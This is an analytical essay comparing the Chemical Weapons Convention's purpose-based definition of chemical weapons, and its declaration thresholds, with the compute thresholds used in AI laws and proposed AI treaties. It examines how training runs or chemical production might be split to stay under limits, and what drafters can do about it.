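# Purpose-based bans and threshold evasion: the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion and limits on AI training

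## Numeric limits on AI training and the problem of staying just below them

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they own. It took effect on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the treaty by collecting declarations from governments and sending inspectors to check them. All 193 parties to the convention are automatically members of the OPCW. The only UN members that have not joined are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

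The Biological Weapons Convention covers germs and toxins. It is older than the Chemical Weapons Convention, has only 15 articles, and has no inspectorate like the OPCW. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. Counts of its membership differ by one. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties and four states that have only signed. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also gives 189 parties for December 2025. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025.

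Both conventions define a weapon by its purpose rather than by a list or an amount. A toxic chemical or a germ is a banned weapon if someone holds it for a purpose the treaty does not permit, a rule that lawyers call the general purpose criterion. AI laws and the leading proposals for AI treaties instead start from a numeric limit on how much computation a developer may use to train a model before some duty or ban applies. A developer can avoid that duty or ban by stopping just short of the limit.

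### What the numbers count

A current AI model is a very large set of numerical settings called weights. In a training run, chips process examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. The speed of the chips is a separate quantity, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s).

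An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip against which others are measured in "H100-equivalents", can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s running at half their rated speed would take a little under eight months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Raising the exponent by one requires ten times as many chips or ten times as long.

Developers usually train AI models in phases. The long first phase, pre-training, builds general ability from a large amount of data. Post-training then adapts the model through fine-tuning on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Post-training has historically taken less compute, but it starts from a model that is already capable, so some proposals set a separate, lower limit for it.

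Regulators worry about what AI models can do, but nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, so they use training compute as a proxy. Models trained with more compute have performed better, fairly predictably, though with occasional surprising leaps. Pistillo and colleagues add that compute is practical to regulate because a developer cannot train without it, can estimate the amount beforehand, and can show it to a verifier afterwards. The amounts used at the frontier also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

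The same article acknowledges that compute is a rough proxy, because it does not track every risk and a better algorithm can reach the same performance with much less of it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want a compute threshold to work as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. The first real example of such a threshold was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set it at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

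### Declaration thresholds and prohibition thresholds

A law can use a numeric threshold in two ways. Above a declaration threshold, someone must report an activity or open it to inspection. Above a prohibition threshold, the activity itself is banned. Staying below a declaration threshold therefore avoids only reporting or inspection, while staying below a prohibition threshold avoids the ban.

The chemical industry makes large amounts of phosgene for use in producing pesticides and medicines, and armies killed people with it in the First World War. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government must declare to the OPCW any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year. A plant that makes 20 tonnes does not have to be declared, but if the owner of the phosgene intends to fill shells with it, those 20 tonnes are a chemical weapon, just as 40 tonnes would be. The 30-tonne threshold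 determines which plants governments must report and has no bearing on what is legal.

If the drafters' only rule had been a ban on making more than 30 tonnes, the 20 tonnes and the shells would have been lawful, and a government could have built an arsenal from plants that each made 20 tonnes.

Licensing falls somewhere between the two. A developer needs permission to go above the line, but the activity stays lawful for anyone who reports it and gets approved, so a licensing line is closer to a declaration threshold. (An authority that refused every application would turn it into a ban, of course.)

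### The limits in force and the limits on paper

Two of the best-known thresholds are in laws that apply today. Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That presumption brings duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The EU amended the Act in May 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the amendment dealt with implementation problems such as missing technical standards and pushed back the deadlines for high-risk systems.

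Enforcement against model providers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases publicly.

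California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers above the threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) still listed SB 53 as current law on 17 November 2026, but noted that a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have enacted comparable laws.

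Both numbers are declaration thresholds, so a developer may legally train a model with 10^27 FLOP if it meets the duties that come with doing so. California's law also allows for risk below its threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) includes a finding that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

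So far, thresholds above which AI training would be banned exist only in proposals. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Under this proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and runs below 10^22 would need neither. The coalition would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

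Three other proposals from 2025 set numeric limits: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists these limits alongside those of Scher and colleagues. It is the source for the table's figures for the three proposals and for the post-training limit of Scher and colleagues.

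| Law or proposal | What the number measures | Limit | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force; figure as adopted in 2024) | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Declaration |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Training compute, later modifications included | 10^26 FLOP | Declaration |
| Scher and colleagues (proposal) | Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| | Post-training compute | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition |
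| | Training compute | 10^22 FLOP | Declaration, with approval and monitoring |
| | Chips kept together | 16 H100-equivalents | Prohibition outside monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (proposal) | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Miotti and colleagues (proposal) | Training compute | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition |
| | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Declaration, with licence |
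| | Computing speed | 10^19 FLOP/s | Prohibition |
| | Computing speed | 10^17 FLOP/s | Declaration, with licence |
| Aguirre (proposal) | Training compute | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition |
| | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Declaration, with licence |
| | Computing speed | 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibition |
| | Computing speed | 10^18 FLOP/s | Declaration, with licence |

The limits in the proposed bans on training compute differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they choose a low limit. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Their agreement would make it illegal to train either model again, but the other three proposals would allow it. Both models are also below the EU's and California's thresholds.

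The limit on chips reinforces the limits on compute. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would need two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. So a developer with a single unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size could evade the approval requirement fairly easily, but would reach the banned level of compute very slowly.

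### Splitting

A simple way to get the result of a large training run without the legal consequences is to split the run among sites, owners, periods or phases so that each part falls below a limit.

Suppose a treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and a developer wants a model that needs 3.2 × 10^24. The developer trains it for 8 × 10^23 FLOP in one data centre, then copies the weights to a second data centre, owned on paper by a different company. Training continues there for another 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and then for the same amount at a third site and a fourth. Each run is a fifth below the limit, but the finished model has used more than three times the compute that the treaty allows for one run.

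What a developer gains by splitting up training to stay below a threshold depends on the kind of threshold. Under a declaration threshold, the developer avoids reports and inspections, but any ban that already applied to the model still applies. Under a prohibition threshold that no other rule backs up, the developer ends up with what the treaty was meant to prevent and can plausibly argue that every step was lawful.

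Drafters can write stricter rules for counting compute. California's law adds up the compute across a model's phases, so fine-tuning after the main run counts toward the same total. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a second threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for anyone fine-tuning a model it already covered. Rules like these would deal with the four data centres if someone discovered that the four runs belonged together. They work less well when the developer stops passing the weights along. If the second company trains a new model on the outputs of the first company's model, it is unclear whether the two should count as one model.

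Drafters can also add a lower limit. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a developer who wanted to reach 10^24 FLOP without asking for approval would have to split the work into at least a hundred pieces, which is a real obstacle. But lower limits cover more people and smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They also expect the dangerous amount of compute to keep falling as algorithms improve, so any fixed limit would become more permissive every year, even if everybody obeyed it.

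Another problem, whatever number is chosen, is that most people who train below a limit are not evading anything. A university group might use 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model of protein structures, exactly as much as each of the four data centres used for its share of the forbidden model. The university's training has a different purpose, but a limit low enough to stop the four data centres would stop it too.

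The chemical and biological weapons conventions make purpose the test of legality. An AI treaty could do the same with a purpose clause, which bans an activity because of its aim. Training below every numeric limit would then be a breach if its aim was to build a model that the limits forbid. Such a clause might catch evasion that numeric limits miss, but somebody would have to prove the aim.

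## How the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon depends on the types and quantities of chemicals an owner holds, as well as on the owner's intentions, which are hard to prove. A government that claims a harmless purpose can still be in breach if its stock does not fit that purpose.

### The text of Article II

The definitions in Article II determine how much the convention forbids. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* gives the full text.

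Paragraph 1 of Article II covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions specifically designed to cause harm by releasing those chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions. Each counts as a chemical weapon on its own. Nerve agent that an army keeps for war is a chemical weapon even if no shell has been built for it, and so is an empty shell designed for nerve agent. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the definition does not cover artillery and aircraft capable of delivering chemical weapons.

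The general purpose criterion, in paragraph 1(a), makes every toxic chemical and precursor a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

Paragraph 2 defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". A weedkiller that harms only plants is outside the definition. Poisons from living things are included because a chemical's origin makes no difference. The definition also covers chlorine at a waterworks and anaesthetics in a hospital, because it depends on what a chemical can do. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical, which includes many ordinary industrial chemicals.

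A definition this broad would be absurd without the exception, and paragraph 9 sets out the purposes that qualify for it:

- (a) "Industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes".
- (b) Protective purposes, meaning those directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. Testing gas masks is an example.
- (c) Military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on a chemical's toxicity "as a method of warfare". The US analysis mentions toxic fuels, lubricants and cleaners.
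- (d) "Law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

The list of permitted purposes is closed, so a purpose that fits none of the four groups is forbidden. As the OPCW points out in *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the convention never expressly defines "chemical weapons purposes". But the words "other peaceful purposes" make group (a) very wide, and in practice the list excludes little except hostile uses.

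### Intent, types and quantities

A chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), describes intent as one element of the definition and types and quantities as an additional "objective element", which protects against abuse of the intent element.

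The 20 tonnes of phosgene meant for shells are a chemical weapon solely because of that intent. The amount is unremarkable for a pesticide manufacturer, so it would pass the types-and-quantities test.

Suppose a government laboratory keeps nerve agent and its director says the agent is for testing gas masks. That purpose is permitted, and nerve agent is a sensible chemical to use for it. But testing needs only small amounts, so if the laboratory has 50 tonnes, the stock is a chemical weapon whether or not the director is telling the truth.

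The type of chemical can also show that a claimed purpose is false. The convention permits law enforcement, which includes catching escaped prisoners, but according to the U.S. government analysis, nobody may use nerve gas to catch them, because the type of chemical must suit the purpose.

The types-and-quantities test works best on chemicals with few legitimate uses and is much weaker for chemicals like chlorine. If a country's industry uses many thousands of tonnes of chlorine a year, ten tonnes set aside for weapons would not look disproportionate, and other governments would need evidence of intent, such as an order for shells or a filling line. AI training is closer to chlorine than to nerve agent in this respect, because when a developer splits a run among four data centres, the amount of compute at any one of them does not reveal the larger run.

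The test also comes without numbers. Article II does not specify how many grams of nerve agent a gas-mask programme needs, so someone who knows the field has to judge. The nearest thing to a figure is in paragraph 8, which defines chemical weapons production facilities. It includes plants making any chemical that could serve as a weapon and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. (Plants with a capacity below one tonne are exempt.)

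### Who has to explain

Paragraph 1(a) bans toxic chemicals except for purposes the convention allows, whereas most laws permit whatever they do not forbid. Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’* (2020) describes this as a ban by default, and adds that the convention never authorises anyone to use a chemical weapon under special circumstances. Police may use a tear-gas grenade in a riot because it is not a chemical weapon when used for that purpose. The same grenade becomes one if an army takes it over to use in battle.

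This makes things easier for a suspicious government, which has to show only that no permitted purpose accounts for a stock of chemicals, not that the stock is meant for war. The holder has to give a permitted purpose that fits the stock.

This changes who does the explaining, but it is not a burden of proof like the one a criminal court would apply. Under Article IX, parties should "make every effort to clarify and resolve" doubts about compliance. According to NACWC, a government with doubts can ask the other party directly or go through the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states. If the government finds the answer unsatisfactory, it can ask for a special session of the Council or of all the parties. It can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site on the other party's territory, declared or not.

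### Why the negotiators chose purpose

Diplomats had considered and rejected limits on particular gases and amounts long before the Convention. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts how a subcommittee of the Washington Naval Conference took up chemical warfare in 1922. The subcommittee concluded that nobody could restrict research into new gases, or the manufacture of existing ones, since peacetime industry needed several of them. Most members thought limits on quantity were unworkable too. They also rejected limits based on the kind of gas or its effects, and thought the only workable measure was a ban on gassing cities and other large groups of noncombatants.

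The conference overruled the subcommittee and agreed to ban the use of gas in war, but the treaty failed. The general purpose criterion first appeared in full about a decade later, in the draft treaty before the disarmament conference of 1932–34. Defining the ban by purpose removes the subcommittee's difficulty, because a factory can keep making a gas for industry while the same gas is illegal as a weapon.

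The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention kept this approach. Paragraphs 1, 2 and 9 already had their final wording in the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), from the August before the treaty opened for signature.

The phrase "general purpose criterion" does not appear in the treaty. The United Kingdom tried to clarify the term and the reasoning behind it in *The Comprehensive Nature of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), a paper for the first conference to review the convention, held that April. According to the paper, the negotiators knew of several kinds of chemical weapon but also wanted to cover any invented later, and a definition by chemical structure would have become "increasingly outdated with time". They also did not want to hinder the peaceful use of chemicals that have military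 uses too.

A toxicity threshold would not have worked either. *Towards the Sixth BWC Review Conference and Beyond* (Meselson and Robinson, 2003) gives the example of lofentanil, a derivative of the anaesthetic fentanyl. Lofentanil causes anaesthesia at a dose hundreds of times smaller than the estimated lethal dose of the nerve agent VX, so any limit strict enough to cover VX would also cover lofentanil.

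The convention's lists of chemicals, called the Schedules, determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The annex that contains them states that "these Schedules do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The United Kingdom paper explains that the negotiators listed only the chemicals that most deserved scrutiny, because checking every plant that could make a chemical weapon or an ingredient of one would have put an unacceptable burden on the OPCW, governments and industry.

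The lists depend on the definition. Under the guidelines in an OPCW handbook (2019), one criterion for putting a chemical on Schedule 1 is that it has been developed, produced, stockpiled or used "as a chemical weapon as defined ...". But lists are easier to work with than purposes. According to the U.S. government analysis, Article II defines chemical weapons, but most parties will probably look at the Schedules to decide what counts as one.

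### A stockpile of tear-gas shells

The fullest worked example of the definition comes from two Harvard professors, the lawyer Abram Chayes and the biologist Matthew Meselson, and their co-author R. Justin Smith. Their June 1994 statement is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They imagine a country that stockpiles 105 mm howitzer shells containing a riot control agent.

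Paragraph 7 of Article II defines a riot control agent as a chemical that is not on any Schedule and that quickly irritates the senses or disables people, with effects that wear off soon after exposure. Tear gas is the familiar example. Since a riot control agent incapacitates people temporarily, it meets the definition of a toxic chemical, and the shells are chemical weapons unless a permitted purpose covers them. Chayes, Meselson and Smith try each in turn:

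- **Peaceful purposes.** Industry, farming, research and medicine have no apparent use for a stockpile of howitzer shells.
- **Protective purposes.** An army might conceivably want a few such shells to train its troops to operate among toxic chemicals. It would not need a stockpile.
- **Military purposes unrelated to toxicity.** Apart from training, there is no obvious military use for the shells that would not be a method of warfare.
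- **Law enforcement.** Police have no legitimate use for howitzer shells.

The quantity is too large for protective purposes, and the form of the weapon rules out law enforcement. The country therefore has a stock of chemical weapons, which it must declare and destroy. Reaching this conclusion does not require a document or a witness to show what the country planned.

The argument stretches the text a little, because paragraph 1(a) applies "types and quantities" to chemicals, while Chayes, Meselson and Smith count the shell as part of the type. But a shell is good evidence of how someone intends to use its contents, and the paragraph on munitions covers the casing once the chemical inside counts as a weapon.

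The example was realistic. Meselson testified in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) that about half of the chemical arsenal UN inspectors found in Iraq after the Gulf War was mortar rounds filled with the riot control agent CS.

### The American reading

US officials took a different view, which would make the howitzer shells legal. Stephen Ledogar, the US representative to the Conference on Disarmament, told the Senate in April 1994 that the convention defines riot control agents separately to indicate that "they themselves are not considered chemical weapons". The convention would then restrict their use only through Article I(5), in which parties agree not to use them "as a method of warfare".

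A respectable argument supports this. If tear gas were already a chemical weapon whenever an army meant to fight with it, Article I(5) would add nothing, and lawyers generally assume that each clause in a treaty adds something.

Chayes, Meselson and Smith reply that Article I(5) has a historical explanation. The United States had maintained that the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas in war, did not cover riot control agents. The drafters of the new convention almost certainly wanted to avoid repeating that dispute, so they spelled out a rule that Article II already implied.

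The rest of Chayes, Meselson and Smith's reply is about the text, and they have the better case on the wording. The definition of a toxic chemical includes temporary incapacitation, which every riot control agent, by definition, causes. Paragraph 9 also lists domestic riot control as a permitted purpose, which would be odd if the chemicals used for it could never be chemical weapons. The U.S. government analysis is inconsistent on this point. It describes riot control agents as "defined separately from chemical weapons", but it also cites training with them as a use allowed by the exception for protective purposes.

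They also object that, under the American reading, a country could produce, test, stockpile and export tear-gas shells in any quantity as long as it did not use them in war. For these chemicals, the convention would do little more than the Geneva Protocol, under which many countries kept stockpiles. Meselson warned the Senate that the loophole would extend to more powerful disabling chemicals that laboratories had not yet produced. Exempting chemicals based on their effects brings back the weakness that the negotiators had avoided by defining weapons by purpose, because a developer can design a new chemical to fit the exemption.

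The United States kept to its reading when the Senate approved the convention in April 1997. The Senate required the president to certify that the treaty did not restrict American use of riot control agents in certain peacetime and peacekeeping operations, even against combatants. A law of January 2006, which appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Transportation, open air testing, and disposal* (2021), declares it US policy that "riot control agents are not chemical weapons". Arms Control Today's *Senate Struggles With Riot Control Agent Policy* reports that the Senate passed the amendment behind the law 98–1, after its sponsor assured colleagues it would not change existing policy.

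Arms Control Law says that only the United States holds this view and calls its position tenuous, partly because Article XXII forbids reservations to the convention's articles. But no other party had formally challenged the American exception when Arms Control Today reported on the amendment.

### Stretching a permitted purpose

A government that accepts the definition can still try to interpret one of the permitted purposes too broadly. The convention does not define "method of warfare", as Clinton (1994) acknowledged in *Message to the Senate on the Impact of the Chemical Weapons Convention* before giving the American interpretation. It also does not make clear whose law a country may enforce with toxic chemicals, or where. A government fighting a civil war could claim that the rebels are breaking national law and that gassing them is law enforcement.

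Chayes, Meselson and Smith proposed guidelines to close these gaps. Law enforcement would cover only actions within a country's legal jurisdiction, which normally means its own territory, or another country's with that country's consent. Operations under UN authority would need the UN's specific approval. Methods of warfare could not count as law enforcement. Riot control agents would be the only chemicals allowed, which would rule out sarin and anything that paralyses people for long. The one exception would be for carrying out death sentences, which the US statute implementing the convention also counts as law enforcement.

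They applied their approach to a 1975 executive order that lets US forces use riot control agents in war "in defensive military modes to save lives", and found that the convention permits nearly everything the United States then intended to do with them. Of the order's four examples, they would allow tear gas against rioting prisoners of war but forbid it where an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack, because removing enemy troops' cover serves a military objective. Whether it could be used in rescue missions or to protect convoys would depend on the circumstances.

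They also reject the idea that each country may judge its own purposes, because governments could then interpret "medical" or "law enforcement" as broadly as they liked. But other governments need information to check such claims, and the convention gives them very little about chemicals held for law enforcement. Article III requires a party to name each chemical it holds for riot control, but not to state the amount. A party does not have to declare chemicals it holds for other kinds of law enforcement at all. Without knowing the quantity, nobody outside the country can tell whether it is consistent with the purpose.

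Inspectors on site could at least see how large a stock was. Meselson and Robinson warn that an exemption for disabling chemicals would make this much less useful, because inspectors who found a large stock of toxic munitions might be told it was for law enforcement and have little more to ask. If the types-and-quantities test applies, they can also question whether the munitions suit that purpose, for example by asking why police would need artillery shells.

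## Lists, quantities and enforcement: what happens below a declaration threshold

Inspectors can question a stock of chemicals only if something leads them to it. They routinely visit only plants that governments have reported to the OPCW, so below the declaration thresholds, enforcing the ban is mostly the job of the government of the country where the plant is located.

### The quantities

The declaration thresholds depend on a chemical's Schedule and are set out in the treaty's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Schedule 1 lists chemicals such as sarin and mustard gas, which have few uses except as weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it makes in bulk. According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, one Schedule 3 chemical, triethanolamine,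 can be turned into nitrogen mustard gas but is also an ingredient of shampoo.

Some plants must report even though they make no chemicals listed on the Schedules. The annex also covers "discrete organic chemicals", meaning nearly every carbon compound with its own name and formula. A site that makes more than 200 tonnes of them a year must report. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a plant making a compound that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so a plant that already handles these elements is a more likely place to make such weapons.

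The table gives the yearly amounts for everything outside Schedule 1, which has rules of its own.

| Chemicals | Example | Declaration above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | Amiton, a toxic phosphorus compound | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
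| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Most carbon compounds | 200 tonnes, whole site | 200 tonnes, whole site |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant |

A plant must count what it produces, processes and consumes toward the declaration threshold for Schedule 2, but only what it produces toward the thresholds for the other groups.

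Chlorine is missing from the table because it is not on any Schedule and contains no carbon. No government has to declare a chlorine plant of any size. The annex also exempts sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons.

A site above the inspection threshold may not be inspected. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the OPCW picks sites partly at random. The annex limits these inspections in each country to three a year plus 5% of the country's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year. Each can last up to 24 hours and requires at least five days' notice. Schedule 2 inspections can last up to 96 hours and require only 48 hours' notice.

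### The one-tonne limit on Schedule 1

Schedule 1 has a true prohibition threshold. A country may not hold a combined total of more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time, or acquire more than that in a year. A government that kept 1.1 tonnes would be in breach even if it used all of it for medical research.

The one-tonne limit applies to a country's total stock, so dividing the stock among laboratories does not avoid it. Ten laboratories with 150 kg each would put their country over the limit.

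A stock below one tonne can also be illegal, because the convention applies a purpose test as well as the numeric limit. The same paragraph of the annex restricts Schedule 1 chemicals to research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, a shorter list than Article II's. It also requires types and quantities to be "strictly limited to those which can be justified for such purposes". A government with 200 kg of sarin therefore has to justify that amount, even though it is below the one-tonne limit.

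The Convention also restricts where and how a country may make these chemicals. Most production has to take place at a "single small-scale facility", which the government approves and the OPCW inspects. The annex forbids production lines set up for continuous operation, so the facility has to work in batches. Each reaction vessel may hold at most 100 litres, and all the vessels larger than five litres may hold at most 500 litres in total. These limits slow down a government that decides to break the rules, much as the proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would slow down a developer.

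The annex allows some production elsewhere:

- One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes.
- Other facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.
- Laboratories that each make less than 100 g a year for those same purposes do not have to report anything or admit inspectors.

The laboratory exemption is the obvious one to exploit by splitting production between sites, but it allows each laboratory to make only a tiny amount. A government would need more than 10,000 laboratories to make a tonne this way in a year, and their output would still count towards the national limit.

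### Dilution and other ways to shrink a number

A company might try to avoid a threshold by diluting a chemical or hiding it inside a longer process. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) sets out how governments should count the chemical in such cases.

The basic rule is to count only the weight of the chemical itself, so twelve tonnes of a 65% solution count as 7.8 tonnes. Diluting a chemical counts as processing it, so a plant that dilutes a large amount of a Schedule 2 chemical has to report the dilution.

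The annex, however, requires a government to declare a weak mixture only if the chemical is easy enough to recover, and the total weight large enough, to pose a risk to the convention's aims. The parties later replaced this flexible test with fixed percentages. Since 2000, a mixture that contains 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or of a chemical in part B of Schedule 2 has needed no declaration. A plant could therefore make 1,000 tonnes of a 30% solution, containing 300 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, without declaring any of it.

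The rule for part A of Schedule 2, which the parties settled in 2009, is harder to exploit. Mixtures containing 1% or less of the chemical are exempt. Between 1% and 10%, a plant is exempt only if the yearly amount of the chemical is also below the inspection threshold, so a producer cannot hide a large quantity just by diluting it moderately.

Under the OPCW handbook, if a plant makes a listed chemical and uses it up in the next step without taking it out of the pipes, the amount still counts as production, provided that the chemical is stable enough to isolate. Without this rule, a company could avoid reporting by joining two processes together.

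Splitting production over time is easier because the thresholds apply to calendar years. A plant that makes 25 tonnes of phosgene in December and another 25 in January stays below the 30-tonne threshold in both years if it makes less than 5 tonnes in the rest of each year. The Schedule 2 rules partly address this by requiring a site that exceeds the threshold in any one year to keep reporting for the next three.

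### One hundred tonnes of phosgene

Suppose a company makes 100 tonnes of phosgene a year at a single plant. Its government must give the OPCW the plant's name, location and main activities, the purpose of the phosgene, and a production range (here, 30 to 200 tonnes). Inspectors would not routinely visit, because the plant makes less than 200 tonnes.

The company now replaces this plant with four smaller ones that make 25 tonnes each. If all four are on one site, whether the company must declare them depends on the country. The treaty requires declarations from sites "that comprise one or more plants" producing more than 30 tonnes, which leaves it unclear whether to add the plants' output together. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) tell companies to add it. In the British example, a company must declare three plants that make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes on one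 site, but not three that make 10, 5 and 6 tonnes. Under this guidance, the company would have to declare its four plants because they make 100 tonnes in total.

The US regulation, *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical* (eCFR), uses nearly the same words as the treaty. But under the instructions from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that collects the declarations, a site adds up production only from plants that each exceed 30 tonnes, so the same four plants would go unreported. An AI treaty that set a compute threshold for each "facility" without defining the word would risk the same disagreement.

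If the company puts the four plants on four separate sites, it does not have to report any of them in either country. The OPCW no longer learns where the phosgene is, who makes it or what it is for.

The OPCW may still learn that the phosgene exists. Besides reporting on individual sites, each government must declare how much of each Schedule 3 chemical the whole country produced, imported and exported, according to the first paragraph of the Schedule 3 rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A national total of 100 tonnes with no declared site to account for it would be a reason to ask questions.

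National totals are a weak check in practice. A government can add up only the production it knows about. The UK government collects figures for its national total from organisations that produce, import or export Schedule 3 chemicals, but according to the handbook, the parties have never agreed guidelines for production totals. The handbook also applies the 30-tonne threshold to the totals, so four plants in four countries could be missing from both the national figures and the site declarations.

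The OPCW compares the exports one country reports with the imports another reports, and the handbook calls the mismatches a "major issue". Most of the causes it lists are innocent, such as clerical errors or shipments that leave in one year and arrive in the next. Someone looking for a hidden programme would have to pick out a suspicious mismatch from many harmless ones.

A plant that drops below a threshold creates a similar problem. Several governments stop declaring it, and the OPCW then cannot tell whether output has fallen or someone forgot to file the declaration. The handbook recommends that governments list such plants anyway.

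None of this affects the ban. All 100 tonnes are still a chemical weapon if the company intends to use them in shells. If it intends to use them in pesticides, even its decision to build small plants is lawful.

A government cannot evade the ban by hiring four private companies to run the plants, either. Under Article I, a party may not help anyone do what the convention forbids the party itself to do. According to the U.S. government analysis, this rules out evasion through other entities. The negotiators could not agree whether a government "controls" a chemical agent developed abroad by a company it partly owns. They avoided the question by making each government responsible for every chemical weapon on its own territory, whoever owns it, and for any it owns or possesses elsewhere.

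The declaration rules have no minimum where the purpose was hostile. On joining, a government must declare every site that has produced a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical for weapons at any time since 1 January 1946, in any quantity or concentration. To comply, the government has to know and admit what the chemical was for, because the amount produced doesn't determine whether a site must be declared.

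### Who enforces the ban below the numbers

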